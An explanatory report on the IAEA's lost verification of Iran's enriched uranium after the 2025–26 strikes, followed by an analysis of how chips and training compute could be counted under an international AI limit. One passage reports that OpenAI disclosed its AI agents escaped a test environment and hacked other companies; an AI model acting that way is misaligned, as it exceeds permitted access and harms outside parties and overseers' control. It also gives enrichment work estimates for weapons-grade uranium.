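On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for not cooperating fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to a visit. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

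The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, a report to the Board dated 4 June 2026, lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material. They include all three enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting, two at Natanz and one at Fordow.

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August. On 9 September Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, in which Iran promised a report on the damaged sites. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into 12 of its 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The thirteenth was a power station in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Iran did not give the agency the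 promised report or access to the damaged sites.

The JCPOA's framework collapsed later that month. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had asked the UN Security Council to restore its older resolutions on Iran, citing Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. The resolutions took effect again on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, whereas the JCPOA had allowed it up to 3.67%. Iran considers their return void, and China also disputes it. China told the Security Council that the resolution endorsing the JCPOA had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter (United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a meeting transcript). Governments therefore no longer agreed on which limit inspectors should verify. When the Board asked on 20 November for regular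 reports on Iran's stockpile, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped a second time. Since then, the IAEA has been able to inspect only Bushehr. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum committing them to negotiate a final deal within 60 days. KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites* reports that the deal would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Within days, the two governments disagreed about whether Iran had also promised to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. On 8 July President Trump declared the memorandum over.

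On 9 September 2026, the Board adopted a resolution that again called on Iran to remedy its breach at once, asked Grossi to report the matter to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, and supported a diplomatic solution. These terms, which include no penalty, come from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of a later IAEA report. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced the resolution and thanked its 13 cosponsors in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it was Iran's first referral to the Security Council for such a breach in 20 years.

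On 27 October Grossi told the Security Council that his inspectors had been ready to return for months. Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, an Egyptian account of the briefing, reports that he suggested going back to the Cairo agreement to settle practical problems at the bombed sites. In his report of 13 November, he asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" towards the inspectors' return. Two days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. Neither side changed its position after the Board met the following week.

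### What the IAEA no longer knows

The agency's last estimate of the stockpile, for 13 June 2025, combines Iran's figures up to the previous day, earlier inspections and the plants' past output. The table converts each amount of uranium held as UF6 to significant quantities by multiplying it by its highest possible enrichment level, then dividing the resulting uranium-235 by 25 kg or 75 kg.

| Enrichment level | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
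|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The lower three rows add up to 8,599.6 kg. If the uranium in the second row is enriched to slightly below 20%, it counts as low-enriched and comes to only half a significant quantity. Iran had another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other chemical forms. With the top row included, the total was 9,874.9 kg, about 49 times the JCPOA's limit.

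Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The other 8 kg was presumably the agency's estimate of what Iran had produced since the last check, and contained less than a fifth of a significant quantity. So the figures were a good account of what Iran had on the day the war began. The agency cannot say how much of that uranium still exists, or where it is.

The uranium at 60% matters most because Iran has already done nearly all the work of enriching it to 90%. By the formula for separative work, turning 49 kg of it into enough 90% uranium for one bomb would take about 62 separative work units (SWU), if the tails were left at 20%. Starting from natural uranium would take roughly 4,800 SWU. A single cascade of 164 centrifuges, each performing 4 SWU a year, could do the 62 SWU in about five weeks.

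The uranium would also be easy to hide. As UF6, the 440.9 kg of uranium weighs about 650 kg and takes up around 130 litres. It has to be kept in small containers, because too much highly enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, but a few vehicles could carry them all. Bombing the known plants also does not rule out further enrichment, because the agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021 and cannot be sure there is no cascade elsewhere.

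In its November report, the agency wrote that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (The Times of Israel). Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked. The agency offered to start by examining the design documents in Tehran, which would not require a visit to the site, but Iran has not accepted the offer. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is inside a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in that complex. If the diplomats are right, an enrichment plant and the material most useful for a bomb may be in the same place.

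Modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report a plant when they decide to build it, would probably have prevented this gap. If Iran had been applying it, inspectors should have had preliminary design information well before June 2025, and time to visit during construction.

### "Cannot verify" and "has been diverted"

The November report states that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This finding is about the agency's evidence, and it would be the same even if every container were still where Iran had left it. When asked about the uranium on 18 November, Grossi replied that the agency could not say where it was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*).

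Indirect evidence suggests that much of Iran's 60% enriched uranium has not been moved far. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in February that the agency and Western powers believed much of the stock was intact. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near the Isfahan plant. In October he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

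None of this would satisfy an inspector. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Iran could have been removing containers, clearing the entrance or protecting it from another attack. Satellite images would show any rebuilding at Fordow, but they might not show 650 kg of UF6 being moved.

The delay also makes a reassuring guess less useful. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, so at the end of July 2025 it told Iran that the check was already overdue. If Iran had removed some of the uranium that summer, it would have had more than a year to enrich it further or turn it into metal before the November report.

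### The steps of a new baseline

To rebuild the account, inspectors first need a new declaration. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) describes Grossi's 2025 request for a special report on Iran's high- and low-enriched uranium and updated design information for every damaged plant. Article 68 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires a report "without delay". To be useful, the report would have to list where each container is, how much uranium it holds, at what enrichment level, and whether it is damaged, along with what Iran believes it has lost. Without such a list, inspectors could count what they found but could not tell whether anything was missing.

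The two sides would then have to agree on how inspectors enter a damaged site. The Cairo agreement addressed Iran's concerns about contamination and building safety. Western governments do not think these are still an obstacle. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reported that in November 2026 these governments cited Grossi as saying that no technical reason currently prevented access.

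After regaining access, inspectors would probably have to measure every container of highly enriched uranium, not just a random sample, because about 62 kg of UF6 enriched to 60% is enough for one significant quantity. An intact seal would still be useful evidence about the container it closes, but it would not show that no other containers were missing.

Measuring the material should not take long. The 5% stock would fill only about four of the standard cylinders commercial plants use for enriched product, though Iran may keep it in smaller ones. Inspectors could weigh the containers and take gamma readings within days, and laboratory results would take three weeks or more. At the 0.2% accuracy that the IAEA expects of enrichment plants, the error on the uranium-235 in the whole 60% stock would be about half a kilogram. If all the containers had survived and Iran presented them, the agency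 could probably tell within a couple of months whether any of that stock was missing.

It could do so because the uranium that inspectors verified before the war must still exist in some form, so they can check any new declaration against the old figure. They have no such figure for the centrifuges that Iran has built since 2021, which is why the agency considers the centrifuge record impossible to restore.

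Finding 440.9 kg at 60% would not by itself show that Iran had removed none. Iran could have removed 42 kg, about one significant quantity, and replaced it by further enriching its less enriched stock. That would take about 600 kg of uranium at 5%, if the tails were at 1%. Inspectors would also have to measure the low-enriched uranium and the tails, and check that the uranium-235 balanced across the whole stockpile. Even this check would miss a replacement made from natural uranium that Iran had never declared.

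Operating records would help fill in the last days before the strikes. The centrifuges had been running since the last inspection, and some UF6 would have been in the cascades, pipes and chemical traps. The plants' logs of what went in and came out could show how much. Iran would also have to account for anything it had moved, diluted or enriched since. Inspectors could compare records of movements at Isfahan with the dates of satellite photographs showing vehicles at the tunnels. Where no outside evidence exists, they would have to rely on the operator's account and on records that Iran has had a long time to prepare.

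### Uranium under rubble

The hardest claim to check would be that some of the uranium was destroyed or buried. One significant quantity, about a bomb's worth, is only 9.5% of the stock enriched to 60%. If Iran reported that a tenth of the containers were under a collapsed tunnel, inspectors would have to find a way to reach them or accept uncertainty about more than one bomb's worth of uranium.

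Dust and soil samples could support part of Iran's account by showing that uranium enriched to 60% had escaped. But the same traces could come from one broken container or ten, so they could not prove that a missing quantity had been lost in an explosion.

If Iran could not dig the containers out safely, inspectors could seal the entrances, install cameras and use satellites to watch for digging. They would have to list the buried uranium separately, as material that Iran had declared but nobody had verified. This seems better than writing it off as lost, because anyone who later recovered it would have to explain where it came from. But the seals could not show whether Iran had removed any containers before the inspectors attached them.

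Diluting the uranium, as the June memorandum proposed, would combine verification with disarmament. Bringing 440.9 kg from 60% down to 3.67% would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors would measure each container before dilution, which would give them much of the new baseline. Afterwards, making enough 90% uranium for one bomb would take about 1,500 SWU instead of 62, assuming tails at the level of natural uranium. But inspectors can supervise the dilution of only the containers Iran brings to them.

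A complete count of the declared stock would also leave older questions open. Iran has not applied the Additional Protocol since February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material and activities until Iran does. The agency's questions about undeclared uranium from before the war are also unanswered. So inspectors could eventually account for all the stock they knew of in June 2025 and still be unable to rule out undeclared material.

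### Is access still owed under threat of attack?

The IAEA holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. When Iran wrote in February 2026 that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", Grossi replied that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. He offered to consider Iran's security concerns in deciding how inspections would work, but not whether they would take place. He told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by TRT World's *IAEA*, that a state cannot stay in the non-proliferation treaty and not comply with its obligations.

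The United States and its European allies also argue that the whole system would suffer if states could choose which obligations to meet. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports this argument from the November Board meeting. It also reports the opposing statement by Iran, Russia and China that full inspections could resume only after the hostilities and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against another attack.

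Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argues that the agency is blaming the wrong party. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes him as saying that the loss of continuity "has a cause", the attacks. He complained that the agency had responded to them with "deadly silence", although it had passed nearly ten resolutions after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981. Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, reports in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* that he also claimed Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not yet used it. The claim that Iran had not used this right is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law and the refusal of nearly every inspection since February 2026.

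The complaint about silence is only partly fair. On 13 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and he recalled earlier resolutions of the agency's General Conference, in which all its members vote. Those resolutions say that an armed attack or threat against a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law and the UN Charter. But Najafi is right that the Board's resolutions on Iran have made demands of Iran and none of the states that bombed it.

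Iran's most practical objection, according to its officials, is that inspection data could help the United States and Israel choose targets. Gharibabadi has suggested that the agency wants to see the damaged plants to assess how well American weapons worked. Iran also says that the $20 million reward the US State Department has offered for information about Iran's nuclear programme could tempt inspectors to spy. On 12 November Grossi wrote to Iran that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

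The published reports contain no evidence that inspection data guided the bombing. An attacker did not need inspectors to find Natanz or Fordow, because their locations had been public for years. The suspicion is understandable, since Israel struck the day after the Board's finding of June 2025 and the war of 2026 began the day after the agency's February report. But that timing does not show that the agency's work caused either attack, and armed forces would presumably have planned operations of that size much earlier.

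A new declaration would be much more sensitive than the old ones. The agency would learn from it which containers had survived, which tunnels were still usable, and where Iran had moved anything since the strikes. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the locations of the uranium to its members, who include the United States. The agency could reduce this risk by reporting quantities to the Board and keeping exact locations to itself, but the Board would have to change its request, and Iran would have to trust the agency's security.

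Iran's objection is less convincing for sites that inspectors already know well. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Iran let inspectors visit undamaged facilities in Tehran and elsewhere despite the danger of further attacks. An attacker would learn little new from a visit to the Tehran research reactor, yet Tabnak reports that after the June memorandum collapsed, Iran did not grant the agency's repeated requests to inspect it.

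### Inspection without protection or enforcement

The IAEA cannot force its way into a plant or defend one. It can report a refusal to its Board, which can refer the matter to the Security Council. In Iran's case, any of the Council's five permanent members could veto new measures. They include the United States, which attacked Iran, and Russia and China, which support Iran's conditions for inspection. Western governments consider the older UN sanctions already back in force. The referral therefore gave Iran little new reason to open its sites.

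The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting, but they also ended the checks that would have shown whether Iran was removing its 60% uranium. Before the strikes, other governments had a close estimate of the size of Iran's large and dangerous stockpile. Afterwards, they were more confident that Natanz and Fordow were no longer operating but knew much less about the material that could supply a hidden plant.

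Inspections are supposed to reassure a state's rivals and so make an attack less likely. Iran's inspected plants were bombed anyway, while its refusal to admit inspectors afterwards has so far brought resolutions, sanctions and the threat of more strikes. Another government that expected the same treatment might decide that a secret plant was safer than a declared one. This would be a considerable risk, because discovery could itself provoke an attack, but inspectors depend on states judging that openness is safer.

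Each side now wants the other to move first. Iran wants the threats to stop before it says where the uranium is, but not knowing where it is gives Iran's opponents a reason to keep threatening. Grossi has tried to separate the technical work from the political settlement, and said on 18 November that much of the technical work could go ahead step by step without waiting for a deal. The undamaged sites in Tehran would be an obvious place to start, because inspectors were there only months earlier and would not need Iran to tell them where material is buried.

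## What a limit on AI compute would ask inspectors to measure

No international agreement limits AI compute, so no inspectors receive declarations of AI chips or visit data centres to count them. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow development together, which would require checking that everyone had slowed down. Inspectors of enrichment plants can measure machines, work and material. Each has a rough counterpart in AI, but some are harder to measure than others.

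### The political setting in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for a pause. The signatories argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

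About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its head, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing.

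Governments have promised less than a limit on AI compute. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Before the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

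On 19 November, just before that meeting, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with President Xi's call to keep AI under human control. The two governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

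Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise concerns how armed forces use their systems, so counting chips would not show whether they had kept it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The United States imposes these controls on China alone, and Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead. A mutual limit would also have to bind American companies, and China would need a way to check that they complied.

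### Chips, operations and models

| Enrichment | AI compute | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | Chips installed | Specialised machines that are hard to make, whose number and type set the capacity | Chips can switch to a different task without any rewiring |
| Separative work | Operations used in a training run | Number of machines, times the rate of work, times the time | Inspectors can calculate separative work from the uranium, but a model does not show how many operations went into it |
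| Stock of enriched uranium | Trained models | Both embody work already done | Anyone who has a model can copy it without using anything up |

Chips are the closest parallel to centrifuges. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, whereas uranium sources and nuclear plants are relatively spread out. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had built. Inspectors could have less trouble counting chips, because a few chip factories are easier to monitor than workshops that could be anywhere in a country.

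A limit on the number of chips, like a limit on the number of centrifuges, would need a way to convert between models. Chip makers publish how many operations per second their chips can perform, but the figure depends on the precision of the numbers used in the calculations, and chips do not reach it in real training runs. An agreement would have to specify the number format and the share of the rated speed to assume.

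Suppose a developer wants to use 10^26 FLOP, the size above which California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about what a leading chip of 2023 could manage, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days:

30,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 8.3 million seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the data centre would draw 42 megawatts, about 1,500 times the average draw of the small centrifuge plant described earlier. The whole run would use about 97 gigawatt-hours, which is 400 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges need to make one bomb's worth of uranium. A very large training run should therefore be harder to hide than a small enrichment plant, at least while it still needs that many chips.

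Inspectors can't measure the operations used to train a model after training ends, the way they can measure separative work after enrichment. A finished model is a file of numbers. Inspectors can estimate the operations from the file's size and the declared amount of training data, but they can't confirm from the file how much data the developer really used or how many times.

A limit per training run also needs a definition of one run. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and later train it with another 6 × 10^25. Each run would stay under a limit of 10^26, but the model's training would total 1.2 × 10^26. The equivalent trick doesn't work with separative work, because the formula subtracts the value of the feed and so accounts for any earlier enrichment. An AI agreement would have to add up all the training behind a model, including that of any earlier model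 it was built from, and inspectors would need records of each stage.

### Copies, traces and permitted uses

The comparison with uranium fails most clearly for the stock of trained models. Inspectors can draw up a material balance because uranium that leaves one place is missing there. If somebody copies a model, the original stays in place, so a balance would not reveal the copy. A model with a trillion internal values, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would fit on a single portable drive. A ceiling like the JCPOA's 300 kg would mean little, since one hidden copy can supply any number of others. Inspectors also could not reverse a violation by removing or diluting the stock unless they knew they had found every copy.

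A limit on compute therefore has to work before the forbidden model exists. In the example above, inspectors would have up to 96 days to notice the run, but with ten times as many chips they would have fewer than ten. This resembles the problem Goldston and colleagues found at large enrichment plants, where inspectors must detect misuse while the operator is still preparing it. If inspectors learned late of excess uranium, they could still hope to find and secure it, whereas a model could by then be in several countries.

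Chips also leave no equivalent of the particles that swipe samples pick up. Baker lists environmental sampling among the main differences between the two fields and sees no obvious counterpart for AI. A uranium particle can reveal activity that ended years earlier, but each new task on a chip overwrites what the last one left in memory. Inspectors would need a lasting record created deliberately, such as the tamper-evident log of chip activity that Baker mentions, and that log could cover only chips that already had it.

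The range of legitimate uses also makes detection harder. A commercial enrichment plant makes a narrow set of products and runs steadily for months, so a change in the enrichment level or the pipework stands out. A data centre may train one model in the morning, run others for millions of customers in the afternoon, and do scientific calculations overnight. The same chips can do all of this in the same racks, so counting them and checking what they are doing are separate problems. Inspectors would learn even less about the chips' use from an exact count than they learn about enrichment from a count of centrifuges.

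### A threshold that would have to keep falling

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, and the IAEA can use the same significant quantity year after year. But the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls every year, because researchers find more efficient training methods.

Estimates of how fast the required compute falls vary widely. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that much of the gain depends on scale and that small models had improved far more slowly. If they are right, a hidden group with few chips would benefit less than the average rate implies.

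The table applies Epoch AI's range to the 96-day run to show how many chips of the same type a developer would later need to reach the same ability.

| Time after the original run | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 year | 16,600 | 10,600 | 5,700 |
| 3 years | 5,000 | 1,300 | 200 |
| 5 years | 1,500 | 170 | 7 |

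These are extrapolations, and the five-year figures deserve especially little confidence. But even the slowest rate matters for an agreement meant to last as long as the JCPOA's ceilings. If bombs improved at the middle rate, the significant quantity would fall from 25 kg to about 9 kg in one year and 1.1 kg in three, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller losses.

A fixed threshold would delay a capability rather than prevent it. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations and a dangerous capability currently needs 10^27. The compute needed would have to halve about 3.3 times to fit under the cap. That would take a little over two years at the middle rate, and between 17 months and almost four years across the range. The delay might be longer, because a cap could slow researchers who need compute to test new methods. A delay may be enough for people like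 Altman, who want time to prepare, but it would not be enough for a government that wants to prevent a capability altogether.

Baker proposes lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps covering high-risk development. Each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection, including some that belong to universities and ordinary companies. The parties would also have to agree on each reduction, or give some body the power to decide. That body would need to know how efficient the best training methods were, and companies keep those methods secret.

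Falling compute requirements also make old gaps in the chip inventory more serious. A hidden store of 1,300 chips might be too small to matter when an agreement began but matter three years later. Hidden centrifuges, by contrast, do not become more capable in storage. The first declaration of chips would therefore have to be more complete than the initial threshold seemed to require.

### Baker's case that the difficulties are manageable

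Baker, who wrote his 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, was cautiously optimistic about verifying AI agreements. He drew on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, US agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia to limit missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. He found that in each field the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations.

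The evidence for that record is uneven. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. For the three missile and warhead treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation. In that case, 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. Few states are known to have tried to cheat the strongest systems, which may partly explain the lack of failures.

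Baker then narrowed the AI problem to training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms built into the chips to help inspectors. He called a difficulty manageable if some nuclear verification system had faced one at least as great and states had still adopted it successfully. He expected most of the resistance to come from three sources:

| Difficulty for AI | Nuclear precedent | Preparation needed |
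|---|---|---|
| Inspections could expose data, software and the locations of data centres | The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases, and inspectors later counted warheads under soft covers | Secure methods that check chips without revealing what is on them |
| Inspections and special hardware cost money | States accept the cost and disruption of IAEA inspections | Affordable hardware, and rules that apply only to very large training runs |
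| Inspectors have no legal powers or precedents | IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and expanded over decades | A limited first system with powers that governments can extend |

He roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as those for nuclear non-proliferation, or less, assuming that the rules cover only large data centres and that ordinary consumer chips offer no way around them. Lower thresholds would make the first assumption harder to maintain and smaller collections of chips more useful for evasion.

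Another weakness of the argument is that Baker draws his precedents from different agreements. The two superpowers disclosed their bases to each other under bilateral treaties, while many smaller states accepted IAEA inspections of civilian plants. An AI agreement might face both the secrecy of the first case and the commercial objections of the second. The precedents show that states overcame each difficulty separately, but not that they could overcome both together.

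By 2026 neither main preparation was complete. The July statement said the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development were still lacking, and its signers work for the companies that would have to use them. Governments also had no first verification system to build on, though the planned incident channel could be a small step towards one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to report to each other. Officials would gain some experience of collecting and sharing sensitive information, but they would not learn how to count chips.

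Baker's premise about political will has held up better, but only partly. He thought states would accept less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they saw AI security as a low priority. He also thought this could change if the risks became more pressing. Company staff, state lawmakers and some national leaders now treat the risks as urgent. But Trump still rejects international regulation, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

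Nuclear verification has weakened since Baker wrote. Inspectors have lost most of their access in Iran, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Inspectors can know how to run a system and still have to stop when a government withdraws its consent or a treaty expires, so neither event shows that the inspection methods failed. Baker's comparison, however, is mainly about getting a system adopted.

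### The case against counting and capping AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects objections from critics of the nuclear comparison, who argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing to count and cap. They say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also say that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that nobody can predict well how AI will develop. On this view, a cap on compute would be more like a cap on electricity or engineering than a limit on bomb material.

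The comparison with enrichment strengthens this objection. Reactor fuel is far less enriched than bomb material, so an agreement can forbid everything in between without depriving anyone of electricity. There is no similar gap between useful and dangerous AI. The largest models, which a compute limit is meant to catch, are among the most commercially valuable. Governments would be giving up something they want, rather than an option they claim not to need, so they would have more reason to refuse the limit and to cheat on it.

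Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, raise a different problem in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. For example, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model can do or whether it will cause harm. Researchers are trying to explain models by examining their internal components, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

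They also point out that AI could change substantially while diplomats negotiate. Even so, they want AI researchers to help develop arms control, and they suggest that governments could begin by building confidence through openness, without agreeing on limits.

Fujimoto and Benz's point about measurement does not rule out a compute limit, because inspectors would count chips and operations rather than judge models. The IAEA likewise measures the material a bomb would need rather than testing whether a state can design one. But the comparison works only if the measured quantity remains a good guide to the danger. Physics guarantees this for uranium, but someone has to keep testing AI models to learn how much compute a dangerous capability now requires. The parties would therefore face the difficulty Fujimoto and Benz describe whenever they set or revise the threshold.

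Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. She found the comparison often useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts for describing rivalry, helps people identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

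One of the failures she discusses is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one work in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Baker gives a more encouraging example from the negotiation of the non-proliferation treaty, when the nuclear powers offered to accept IAEA inspections of their own commercial plants. This eased fears that inspections would put everyone else at a commercial disadvantage. The American chip controls of November 2026 resemble the Baruch Plan more than this offer, since they restrict China without opening any American data centre to inspection.

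Hatz's sample cannot show how good the comparison is, because she included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. Scholars who think the comparison is useless were unlikely to be included. The uses she identifies also require less similarity between the technologies than verification does. A negotiator can learn from a failed treaty even if the technologies have little in common, but an inspector can borrow a method only if there is something comparable to measure.

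## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors could verify a ceiling on AI chips with the same kind of balance that they use for centrifuges:

chips made − chips destroyed = chips installed + chips in storage

New AI chips should be easier to count than new centrifuges, because so few factories make the chips. The millions of chips that companies sold before anyone kept a register are harder to count.

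### How many chips matter

An inspectorate would need a benchmark like the IAEA's significant quantity to judge how large an error in its chip count it could tolerate. One candidate is the number of chips needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is about 29,000 chips, if each is rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that.

The most detailed survey of ways to count and monitor such chips is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, at about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the run would need about 40 MW, including cooling.

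That is small compared with the largest data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher wrote with others, compares the power use of a data centre holding hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. A site with 300,000 H100s would draw about 390 MW, and a tenth of the site would be enough for the whole training run.

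### Records from the factories

Inspectors would start with the companies that make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

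Inspectors could check these companies' records against each other. Suppose each chip of a certain model needs six stacks of memory. If the memory makers delivered 660,000 stacks and the packaging plant reported 100,000 finished chips, 60,000 stacks would be left over, enough for another 10,000 chips. Some of those stacks would be in stock or would have failed tests, and inspectors could ask to see them. To hide the extra chips, companies in different countries would have to falsify their records so that they still matched.

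Scher and Thiergart would also put inspectors and cameras in the factories to check their claimed capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. In the worst case, they write, governments could stop production altogether. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. An agreement would also have to cover China's own chip factories, whose output would not appear in TSMC's records.

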